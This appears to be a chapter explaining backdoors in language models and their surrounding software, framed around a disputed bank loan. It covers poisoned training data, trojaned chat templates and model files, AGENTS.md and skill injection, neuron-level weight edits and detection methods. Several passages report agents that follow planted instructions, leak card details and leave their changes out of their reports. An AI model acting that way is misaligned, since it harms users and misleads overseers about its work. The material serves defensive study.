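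Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues used clean text to continue training models with the German-switching backdoor, the backdoor's success rate slowly declined, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

A defender can also try something more active than clean training. The idea is to plant a second backdoor whose trigger the defender knows, then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor goes too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-weight model. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of cases. Of the rest, 15 originals persisted, 10 survived in part, and in 19 the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. (These add up to 44 cases, which is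 38% of 115, although the paper gives the surviving share as about 44%.)

Unlearning the second backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived. When the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18. Removal is harder when an attacker plants several backdoors. With up to four in the same model, the defender's planting step erased only about 36% of them. But if the defender knew one of the triggers and trained it away, the success rates of the other backdoors were also below 5% in 52 of 60 tests.

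These results are encouraging for a defender who doesn't know the trigger, but they come from one model and from backdoors that nobody had designed to resist removal. Every poisoned example also contained a phrase that signalled the trigger, and backdoors with the same type of trigger shared the same phrase. This may help explain why Huang and colleagues found that an original backdoor never fully persisted when the defender's trigger was of the same type. A backdoor planted without such a phrase might be harder to remove. A bank that tries this treatment after a disputed loan should keep a copy of the old weights, since the treatment destroys evidence of what was in them.

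### Whether poison gets past selection

Someone who publishes poisoned documents on the web cannot control what a developer collects, and developers remove duplicates, spam and low-quality text before training. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training set, so they did not test whether poisoned documents would be collected and pass these filters.

Needing only 250 documents helps the attacker. If one in a hundred got through filtering, publishing 25,000 would be enough, and a program could write that many. Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical large training set. That is well over a thousand times the poisoned share of their largest model's training data. But quality filters look for pages of gibberish, and if a filter catches all of them, publishing more is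 useless. Poison that reads like normal text is more likely to get through.

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether poisoned agent recordings would survive selection. Other AI models assessed the web recordings in two rounds, and enough poisoned ones passed to plant the backdoor. The researchers also ran four commercial and open screening models over the data. On the directly poisoned datasets, none caught more than 7.8% of the poisoned examples. On the poisoned environments, the best model caught 69.3% with no false alarms, which would leave about 380 of the 1,242 web examples. In the direct attack, the backdoor first showed an effect at 225 examples, so 380 might be enough to plant one, though perhaps only a weak one.

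An often-cited example outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages and seem to attract few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that four chatbots repeated such claims in only 5% of answers and cited the network in 8%, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered.

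The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap, but neither figure is strong evidence about training data. Chatbots that cite a specific article have usually found it through a web search, as in Pliny's song-lyrics stunt. Neither study found a trigger, and Banerjee treats systematic ideological bias as a separate kind of subversion from a backdoor. The Pravda evidence shows that an organised group can expose AI systems to its material, but not that the material was selected for training or could plant a hidden rule.

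*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) comes closer, since its experiments put slanted public comments into the training data itself. When such comments made up 0.1% of the tokens, a 65-million-weight model preferred the side they favoured 73.9% of the time, against 55.3% for a clean model. Fine-tuning shrank this gap from 18.6 points to 7.4, and it left less than 15% of the effect in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion weights. Backdoors may not fade in the same way, because fine-tuning data will rarely contain an attacker's trigger, whereas a bias shows up in everyday answers, where ordinary fine-tuning can correct it.

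## Backdoors in the software around the model

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the software around the weights. This software controls what text the model reads and what happens to its answer. At the bank, it includes the program that loads the model, the template that formats each loan application, the tools the agent can call and the notes it keeps.

### Files that run code when they load

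Loading a model can run code. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, and a model's repository can also contain scripts. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that the security company JFrog found on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. The model's configuration file pointed the loading program to the attacker's code. If the user had allowed the repository to run its own code, the attacker's code ran before the program read any weights.

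In May 2026 a similar attack reached far more people. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and included a loading script that fetched password-stealing software. The repository had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

Code that runs while a model loads could easily install a backdoor. At the bank, it could wait until the hash check had passed, then add a rule in memory that approves any application with the misspelt street name, while the weights file on disk still matched its hash. Malware that steals passwords as soon as it runs isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, because it has no trigger.

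### The program that writes the model's input

A chat model reads one continuous text, in which special markers show where each speaker's words begin. Before every reply, a small program called the chat template builds this text by putting markers around each message so far and joining the messages together. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, so they can also insert text of their own.

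Many people who run models on their own machines download them as GGUF files, which contain both the weights and the chat template. Developers usually release only the full-sized weights, and volunteers make the smaller GGUF versions. Users therefore often run a template that a third party packaged and could have altered.

Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, described how an attacker could exploit this, and Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured the results. The attacker downloads a genuine GGUF file, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and republishes it. If T is the original template and *m* the conversation, the new template T′ produces

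- T′(*m*) = π + T(*m*) if the user's latest message contains the trigger τ
- T′(*m*) = T(*m*) otherwise

where π is the attacker's instruction and + joins the two texts. The instruction comes before the operator's own, in the position to which models give most authority, and the user never sees it. In the bank's case, τ could be the misspelt street name and π an order to approve the application. Without the trigger, the model reads exactly the text it would have read anyway.

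Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. In one experiment, the phrase "please answer precisely" triggered an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. In another, a request for references made the model insert the attacker's web address.

| Average result across models | Clean template, no trigger | Poisoned template, trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 89.6% | 14.8% |
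| Attacker's address inserted visibly | 0% | 90% |
| Attacker's address hidden in a web-page comment | 0% | 81% |
| Attacker's address inserted in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become, one model said a doctor instead of a priest. The paper's summary gives success rates above 80% for inserting addresses, but the encoded version did not reach that level. The researchers also used three of the 18 models to compare four inference engines, the programs that load and run models. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average from those on the engine used in the main tests, which is expected because every engine runs the template before the model receives any text.

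The backdoor also worked on agents. In one demonstration, the words "Card Number" and "CVV" on a checkout page triggered the payload in a shopping agent. The agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker, then completed the purchase normally. This happened in all four triggered runs and in none of the three that never reached a checkout. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents' resistance to prompt injection, two models carried out the attacker's task in 60.9% and 68.9% of triggered runs, and a third model did so in 19.2%. AgentDojo's own defence, which marks off untrusted material such as emails, made no measurable difference because the attacker's instruction wasn't in that material.

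An operator can read a template and compare it with the one the developer published. But many companies customise their templates for good reasons, so most differences are innocent. An attacker can also encode the trigger to get past a search for suspicious patterns. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, its scanners raised no warning. An investigator who has the file after a disputed loan may still be able to read both the trigger and the payload, though, which is much better evidence than a set of weights.

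### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

Poisoned templates may have been confined to research until late 2026. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson surveyed about 157,000 GGUF models for the software company Splunk in January 2026 and found nothing malicious. But the analysis narrowed the models' templates to roughly 50 worth inspecting, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates that April. The narrowing could have missed a template poisoned by a change of a few lines.

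On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious models from two accounts and treats the accounts as separate actors. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

| Account | Models | Downloads | When the template acts | What it tells the model to do |
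|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Every reply | Begin with a command that, if the user runs it, starts a hidden program |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | The user's message contains "What is" | Use the agent's tools to download and run a script |

Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. Each file contained a Windows program for spying on and controlling the user's computer, placed after the weights, where loading software never reads. On 26 November the account replaced both templates twice. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the second replacement searched more of the user's computer for the model file. Anyone who inspected the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. A bank therefore needs to approve one exact model file and review every update as if it were a new model.

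Some of this has independent support. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from a German trade publication, found through Hugging Face's interface that all five repositories were disabled by 29 November. It also found a model on another hub, Ollama, whose file had the same hash as one in Düzgün's analysis. The Liberty Times, a Taiwanese national newspaper, covered the discovery in *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！* (2026) but reported no checks of its own. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, writes that Hugging Face disabled the repositories for breaching its content policy. Hugging Face does not seem to have published its own account.

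Faisal counts 226,310 GGUF repositories in the scan, so about one in 45,000 was found to be malicious. This is a minimum, since the scan could miss a well-disguised template, excluded repositories that had already disappeared, and did not check weights for backdoors. The number of victims is even less certain, and nobody has published a count of infected computers. Düzgün acknowledges in the text of his report, despite its title, that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Loading Mir2k's models did no harm unless the user also ran the command, and copies downloaded before 26 November never displayed it.

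The hub's virus scanning offered little protection. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the company scans every file at each update, but KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's documentation limits scanning to files under 2 GB, which would exclude many language models.

### Instruction files and the agent's own report

Coding agents look for instructions in a project's files, often in one called AGENTS.md that describes the project's conventions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how a malicious code library can exploit this. NVIDIA's security testers built a small program that used such a library, then asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change the program's greeting from "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI".

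When Codex built the program, the library ran and checked for a setting that showed it was running inside Codex. It then wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program, ignore the developer's request, and describe only that request in the summary. Codex added the delay and a comment asking any AI that summarised the change not to mention the delay. Codex's summary left it out. The greeting in the altered program that NVIDIA published is still "Hello, World!".

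OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that the attack did not significantly increase the risk from a malicious library and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since a library that can write an instruction file can already run harmful code itself. But the agent put the delay into the developer's own code, where it would remain after someone removed the library. The change would also appear in the project's history as the work of an agent acting on the developer's request.

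Fogel and colleagues saw a similar omission when they poisoned the template of a model running in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The request "make it production ready" triggered an instruction to add a link to the attacker's script. The agent did the legitimate work and added the link, but mentioned only the legitimate work in its explanation.

An attacker can therefore also tamper with an agent's report to a human. If the bank's agent writes a reason for each decision, a poisoned template could make it approve a bad loan and falsely record that it had verified the applicant's income. NVIDIA's developer could still have found the delay in the list of changed lines, which ordinary software produces by comparing files. The bank needs a similar record that does not depend on what the agent writes.

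Besides giving an agent direct orders, as in NVIDIA's test, an attacker can hide malicious code in a skill, a package of instructions and code examples that someone publishes for agents to load. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) put malicious code in the examples of 1,070 generated skills, expecting agents to copy and run it during normal work. They tested the skills on eight combinations of model and agent software. The attacks succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, whereas openly malicious instructions never worked against the best-defended combination. An automated check of the skills' code caught 90.7% of the attacks, but 2.5% got past both this check and the model's own safeguards. These figures are for cases where the victim's agent has already loaded the skill.

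### Tool descriptions and stored memory

An agent chooses between tools by reading a short description of each, often written by its supplier. A dishonest supplier can write a description that makes its tool look like the obvious choice. At the bank, a supplier could describe its credit-check tool as the most accurate for a certain kind of applicant, then have it return false scores for those applicants.

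In a second agent benchmark, Fogel and colleagues gave each agent a set of legitimate tools and one malicious tool. Even with a clean template and no trigger, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B used the malicious tool in 17.2% of runs, which the researchers attribute to its readiness to try tools with plausible descriptions. A poisoned template raised this to 33.5%. Another model, Mistral-8B, used the malicious tool in 83% of runs with the poisoned template. Adding a warning to the prompt as a defence cut that to 36.2%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

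Some agents also save notes to use in later sessions. Suppose a dishonest applicant gets the bank's agent to save a note that a certain employer's salary letters need no checking. The agent may read the note months later, while handling someone else's application, and the employer's name then works as a trigger. That later application would contain nothing suspicious. To trace the decision to its cause, an investigator would need to know what was in the agent's memory at the time and where each note came from.

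### Converted models and Thompson's compiler

Before a model runs on a particular machine, software often converts it. One common conversion is quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. *Mind the Gap* shows that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well until its weights are rounded. Many slightly different weights round to the same value, so the attacker can adjust the original without changing the rounded version. In tests on three models, the attack changed how often they wrote insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. The attack does not tamper with the conversion software, and a bank that tests only the original model will miss the problem.

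An attacker can also tamper with the conversion software. A compiler translates a program, or a model, into instructions for a given chip. A tampered compiler could add an instruction to a model with clean weights so that it approves any application with the misspelt street name. Checking the hash of the weights beforehand would not reveal this, so the bank might read the compiler's source code instead.

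Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why this isn't enough. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they use the existing version of the compiler to build the next one. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

1. Add a rule to the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it inserts a secret password.
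2. Add another rule so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both rules.
3. Compile this source code once, install the result, and delete both rules from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler still puts the password into every login program it compiles and both rules into every new compiler. Someone could read all of the source code without finding the backdoor.

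The standard defense is to use a second, independent compiler, a method the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed as diverse double-compiling. Suppose the bank has the source code S and a suspect compiler A, supposedly built by compiling S with itself. The bank first compiles S with an independent compiler B. The result, C, will not match A bit for bit, because B translates programs differently, but it should behave as S specifies. The bank then compiles S with C. If A has not been tampered with, A and C follow the same rules, so the new compiler should be identical to A, whereas any hidden rule in A would show up as a difference.

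The test requires compilation to give the same result every time, since even a timestamp could cause a mismatch. It also fails if B contains a matching backdoor, although an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers to achieve this. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read that code. The bank could use this method to check the software that converts its loan model, but not the model itself, which has no readable source code.

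## Backdoors written directly into the model's weights

An attacker who can write to the weights file, and knows which weights to change, can insert a backdoor without poisoning data or tampering with software. The attacker could be an employee with access to the finished model, a thief with that employee's password, or a stranger who republishes a modified copy on a hub. At the bank, the suspects would include the startup's engineers and whoever published the model they started from.

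The difficulty is knowing which weights to change. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Lazarus, that plants a backdoor by rewriting fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a layer of the network. All five researchers work at Microsoft, which says it has not seen attackers use the technique.

### How one neuron can write one word

A language model summarises the text so far in a long list of numbers, *h*. Each layer adds to the values in this list. After the last layer, the model compares *h* with a stored direction for each token in its vocabulary and gives the highest probability to the token whose direction matches best.

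A neuron in these models has three sets of weights. The gate weights *g* and the "up" weights *u* determine how strongly it responds to *h*, and the output weights *d* determine what it adds to the list. Its contribution is

silu(*g*·*h*) × (*u*·*h*) × *d*

where *g*·*h* is the sum of the numbers in *h*, each multiplied by its gate weight, and silu(*z*) = *z*/(1 + e^(−*z*)). This function is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, and close to zero when *z* is large and negative. A gate score well below zero therefore keeps the neuron almost silent.

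The basic form of Lazarus makes *g* and *u* equal, so a neuron with gate score *z* adds *z*²/(1 + e^(−*z*)) times *d*. Suppose an attacker chooses weights that give *z* = 5 when a loan application contains the misspelt street name and *z* = −5 when it doesn't. The neuron adds 24.8 times *d* in the first case and 0.17 times *d* in the second. Doubling *g* and *u* raises the output for applications with the misspelling to about 100 times *d* and reduces the unwanted output for the others to about 0.005 times *d*.

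The attacker points *d* towards the token "approve". If "reject" was ahead by 10 points and each unit of *d* shifts the gap by half a point in favour of "approve", the misspelling makes the original neuron shift it by about 12 points, which reverses the decision. Without the misspelling, the neuron shifts the gap by less than 0.1 points.

A longer payload needs about one neuron per token. The gate of the third neuron, for example, must open only when the trigger is present and the model has just written the first two tokens of the payload. One neuron can detect this combination because the earlier layers have already extracted most of the information it needs. Zeng and colleagues found that a linear classifier, reading the list just before the last layer, could often detect whether the text contained the trigger. They edit the last layer for this reason, and because changes there affect the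 next token most directly.

### Putting dormant neurons to work

Rewriting a neuron destroys whatever it did before, so Lazarus targets neurons that do almost nothing on ordinary text. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, has more than 12,000 neurons in its last layer. The method shortlists the 256 that contribute least, then picks from them one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal would change the model's predictions least. Many neurons are suitable, since switching off 128 of them together moved, on average, at most about 2% of the probability between tokens.

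The attacker then calculates new weights from example sessions with and without the trigger, and can refine the weights with a few hundred training steps that change only the chosen neurons. In the main tests, the payload was a harmless command that prints a marker. The triggers included ordinary strings such as "yml" and "django", which appeared in about half of the agents' sessions.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used for fitting | Attack success rate | Leaks without the trigger |
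|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | none seen |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | none seen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | none seen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | none seen |

Success rates on Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT ranged from 51% to 99.5% across different setups, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which calls the two models "equally vulnerable". Their test was harder than Nemotron's, however, because it included agent software that was absent from the fitting examples, while Nemotron used the same software throughout. The results show that all three models can be backdoored this way, but not that it is equally easy for each.

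The count of 23 examples covers only the fitting. The researchers had already used 1,608 trigger-free examples to choose Nemotron's seven neurons, and they used a separate set to choose among 18 settings. An attacker could produce all of these examples by running the model, so the attack still requires few resources.

Most of the success rates come from recorded sessions, in which the model predicts each token of the payload after seeing the correct earlier ones. When Nemotron generated its own text, it produced the payload in about 99% of triggered sessions. With one of the two kinds of trigger, it also produced the payload in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger, or about three in 2,169. At that rate, anyone watching the commands of an agent that handles thousands of requests a day would notice the backdoor fairly soon.

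An agent's software also accepts commands only in an exact format, which differs between products. To make a single edit of Qwen work across formats, Zeng and colleagues rewrote 60 neurons and fitted them on 15 formats. The success rate was 74.8% on one of those formats, 26.2% on another and 40% on a format outside the 15. In most of the failures on the format with the lowest rate, the model got the whole command right and only the punctuation around it wrong. The figure of "fewer than ten neurons" therefore applies to an attacker who knows what software the victim runs.

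Zeng and colleagues credit Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.5 model, with the core idea of editing dormant neurons one by one and chaining them together. They write that it discovered this "autonomously" in February 2026, but they also describe "a targeted use" of the agent, so someone had presumably told it to work on the problem. An attacker with a similar agent may not need much expertise in neural networks.

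### Why a short payload is enough

The number of edited neurons limits the length of the payload but not the damage it can do. A command of only a few tokens can download and run a script of any length. The script runs with the agent's permissions.

The Hacker News describes a demonstration in which a Nemotron model with ten edited neurons was repairing a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. Then a connection error from the server triggered the backdoor, and the model wrote a command that downloaded and ran a remote script with full administrator rights inside the test environment.

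At the bank, a script running as the agent could sign any letter the agent could, including approvals for people who had never applied. The bank could limit this by keeping the signing key in a separate program that signs only letters with a matching application. This would help even if nobody ever found the backdoor.

The edits barely change benchmark scores because the chosen neurons originally contributed little and their new gates stay nearly shut without the trigger. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the original Qwen completed 41 of 88 tasks and the two edited versions completed 37 each. Each task was attempted only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original answered 65.8% correctly and the edited versions answered 65.4% and 65.8% correctly.

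### Adapters, graphs, compression and swapped files

An attacker can also leave the main weights alone and tamper with an adapter. The usual kind, LoRA, stores two thin matrices *A* and *B* for each large weight matrix *W* it adjusts, and the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin side is 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million, which is still enough for a backdoor. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) presents an attack on published adapters that doesn't require their original training data. The attacker generates substitute examples suited to the adapter's task, adds triggers to some of them, and trains on the result. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports high success rates for this attack on six public adapters.

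Attackers can also target the computation graph, the list of operations that a machine performs with the weights. Some model files contain both. An attacker could add a branch to the graph that replaces the model's answer with an approval whenever the input contains the misspelt street name. *Mind the Gap* lists such malicious modules among the established kinds of backdoor and cites examples from 2020 and 2023. Retraining the weights would not delete the branch, because it isn't stored in them. But a graph is much easier to read than weights, and an inspector who compares it with the published design should see the extra operations.

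Compressing the weights to fewer bits can itself trigger the backdoor, as in the attack from *Mind the Gap*. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes a defence and considers three results of such attacks: the compressed model inserts the attacker's content into its answers, refuses harmless requests, or obeys harmful ones that the original refused. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) notes that an insider may know which compression method the victim will use, while an outsider has to guess from common defaults. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who doesn't know the method and supplies only an adapter.

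When compression activates a backdoor, a bank can often catch it by testing the compressed model, since the bad behaviour may need no other trigger. A hash is less helpful if the bank does the compression, because this creates a new file that won't match the publisher's hash for the original.

The simplest method is to replace the whole model file. An insider can train a poisoned model elsewhere, test it, and copy it over the approved one, though regular hash checks should expose the swap. Outsiders have to persuade people to download the replacement. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks.

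### Whether direct edits leave clear traces

Banerjee argues that direct changes to weights are probably a lower priority than poisoned training data because they are fairly easy to detect and leave "clear forensic signatures". Banerjee's examples are crude attacks. One sets many weights to zero, which anyone who looks at the file can see. The other adds random noise, which suddenly raises the model's loss, a measure of prediction error. Developers routinely record the loss at each checkpoint, so the jump would stand out. Banerjee adds that developers in a hurry may not look.

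Both examples are sabotage, which makes the whole model worse. Lazarus does not conspicuously set anything to zero, and whether it shows up in the loss depends on how carefully the attacker refines the edit. Zeng and colleagues measure the change in ordinary predictions by KL divergence, which equals the expected rise in loss on text written by the original model. In one Nemotron test, the basic edit had a divergence of 2.82, which means the original model's tokens became about 17 times less likely on average. Any developer who checked the loss would notice that. After refinement, the divergence was 0.0022, which means the tokens became only about 0.2% less likely. The loss on a developer's own test text could change by a somewhat different amount, but a shift this small would be easy to miss.

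The traces are much clearer to someone who has the original file. The hashes differ, and a number-by-number comparison shows changes in just 21 sets of weights, three for each of the seven neurons. Ordinary training changes weights broadly, so such a concentrated change is suspicious. The output weights may also reveal the payload, since each set points towards one of its tokens. Seven neurons that together spell out a command would be hard to explain as an accident, and poisoned training data rarely provides such good evidence of intent.

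Banerjee's judgement is therefore strongest for developers who keep trustworthy checkpoints and compare them with what they release. It is weaker for the bank, which never had the startup's checkpoints. If the attacker edited the public model before the startup downloaded it, the startup's "original" contains the backdoor too. Zeng and colleagues' detector needs no original, but it misses some backdoors and flags some clean models. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says that reliable detection requires a comparison with the unmodified weights (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

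A comparison can show that someone edited the file, but not who did it or when. In the disputed loan, the bank can write to its own copy of the weights. After the borrower produced the signed letter, someone at the bank could spend an afternoon adding a backdoor that approves applications like the borrower's, then present the edited file as proof of tampering. The borrower could rebut this only if someone other than the bank had recorded a hash of the weights before the dispute began.

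## Whether a backdoor can be detected

Without a trustworthy earlier copy of the model, the bank has to look for a backdoor in the file it has. Researchers can often find the kinds of backdoor built so far, but cryptographers have proved that in certain kinds of model an attacker could plant one that no practical inspection would reveal.

### Searching the weights for an edit

Zeng and colleagues tried to detect their own attack, Lazarus, which rewrites a few nearly inactive neurons in a model's last layer. They collected 114 edited models and 103 clean ones and had two AI models inspect each file without the original for comparison. Each inspection could last up to two hours and ended in a verdict of tampered, clean or undetermined.

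| Inspector | Edited models called tampered | Edited models called clean | Clean models called tampered | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

The other inspections ended without a decision. Astra never called a model clean, so a bank could not get reassurance from it. Opus did call models clean, including 47 that had been edited.

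The researchers also built an automatic detector, based partly on the AI inspectors' methods. It measures five features of the last layer, such as whether a neuron's weights are unusually large and whether its output points towards a particular token. They fitted it on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

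Three false alarms in 31 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2% to 26%. The edited models were all variations on six basic edits, so the detector's training data almost certainly included models very similar to the edited ones in the test. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it on only one family of edits. An attacker who had read their paper could try to design an edit that avoids the five features.

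### What an alarm is worth

If a hub holds 100,000 models and 100 of them contain a Lazarus edit, the detector would flag about 91 of the edited models and about 9,690 (9.7%) of the 99,900 clean ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged models would contain the edit.

In general, if a share *p* of models are tampered with, the detection rate is *t* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are true is

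*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half of the hub's alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate *f* would have to fall to about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low, someone would have to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. Astra's direct inspections would do better than the automatic detector, with about 73 true alarms and 970 false ones, but still only 7% of its alarms would be true. Inspecting the whole hub could also take up to 200,000 hours of running time.

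The rate of one in 1,000 is an illustration, because nobody knows how many published models have tampered weights. Even the November 2026 scan of Hugging Face didn't check for them.

A bank with a disputed loan is examining one model that it already has some reason to suspect. An alarm multiplies the odds of a Lazarus edit by 91.4/9.7, or about 9.4. If the other evidence put the chance of an edit at one in ten, an alarm raises it to about one in two, but a chance of one in 1,000 stays below 1%. The bank therefore can't rely on the alarm alone, and also has to show that someone had the access and opportunity to edit the file.

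### Recovering the trigger

A recovered trigger would be better evidence than an alarm, because anyone with the model could try it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that looks for triggers without knowing what the payload is. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and works roughly as follows:

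1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, so that it invents a message itself. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks words. Many of the outputs will contain pieces of the poisoned training data, often with the trigger.
2. Collect the fragments of text that recur across the outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and score how much it behaves like a trigger.

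The score combines three signs. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens have little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt, as if it were processing the trigger separately. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and very different from what the model produces without it.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. In one experiment, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which the models split into several tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single one of those tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, but the researchers saw no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it needed.

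*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reports that, for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models it is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%.

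Microsoft says the scanner needs access to the weights, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss some kinds of backdoor. A trigger defined by topic or tone may be hard to extract from a model's memory. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it tests the scanner's premise rather than the whole scanner.

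Lazarus may escape the scanner for a different reason. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples in fine-tuning. An attacker who calculates new weights for seven neurons doesn't train the model on poisoned text, so the model may have little of it to leak. The Lazarus detector, in turn, checks only for traces of direct edits in the last layer, so a bank would want to use both tools.

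A bank investigating a disputed loan knows that any payload would be an approval. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied whether knowing the payload helps to find a trigger defined by its meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal state that would produce the payload, then tried to interpret those changes. This recovered the trigger in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using rewards to train a poisoned model to infer and output its own trigger.

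### Seven years of TrojAI

The largest organised test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is fast but became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

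In a 2024 round on language models, four teams achieved a perfect score of 1.0. The score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. But the round included only backdoors with attack success rates above 95%. When the testers tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5. In a round on question answering, by contrast, weaker backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

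An attacker might therefore choose an unreliable backdoor. Someone who can keep trying, such as a dishonest applicant who applies repeatedly, needs only a small chance of success each time.

TrojAI also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, shortcuts that a clean model learns from its data. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may take grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this much like a planted trigger. So even a working trigger doesn't prove that someone tampered with the bank's model. If one employer's name happened to appear mostly in good applications in the honest loan records, the model may approve almost anyone who mentions that employer. A row of rare punctuation marks that makes the model run a particular command would be much harder to explain as a natural trojan.

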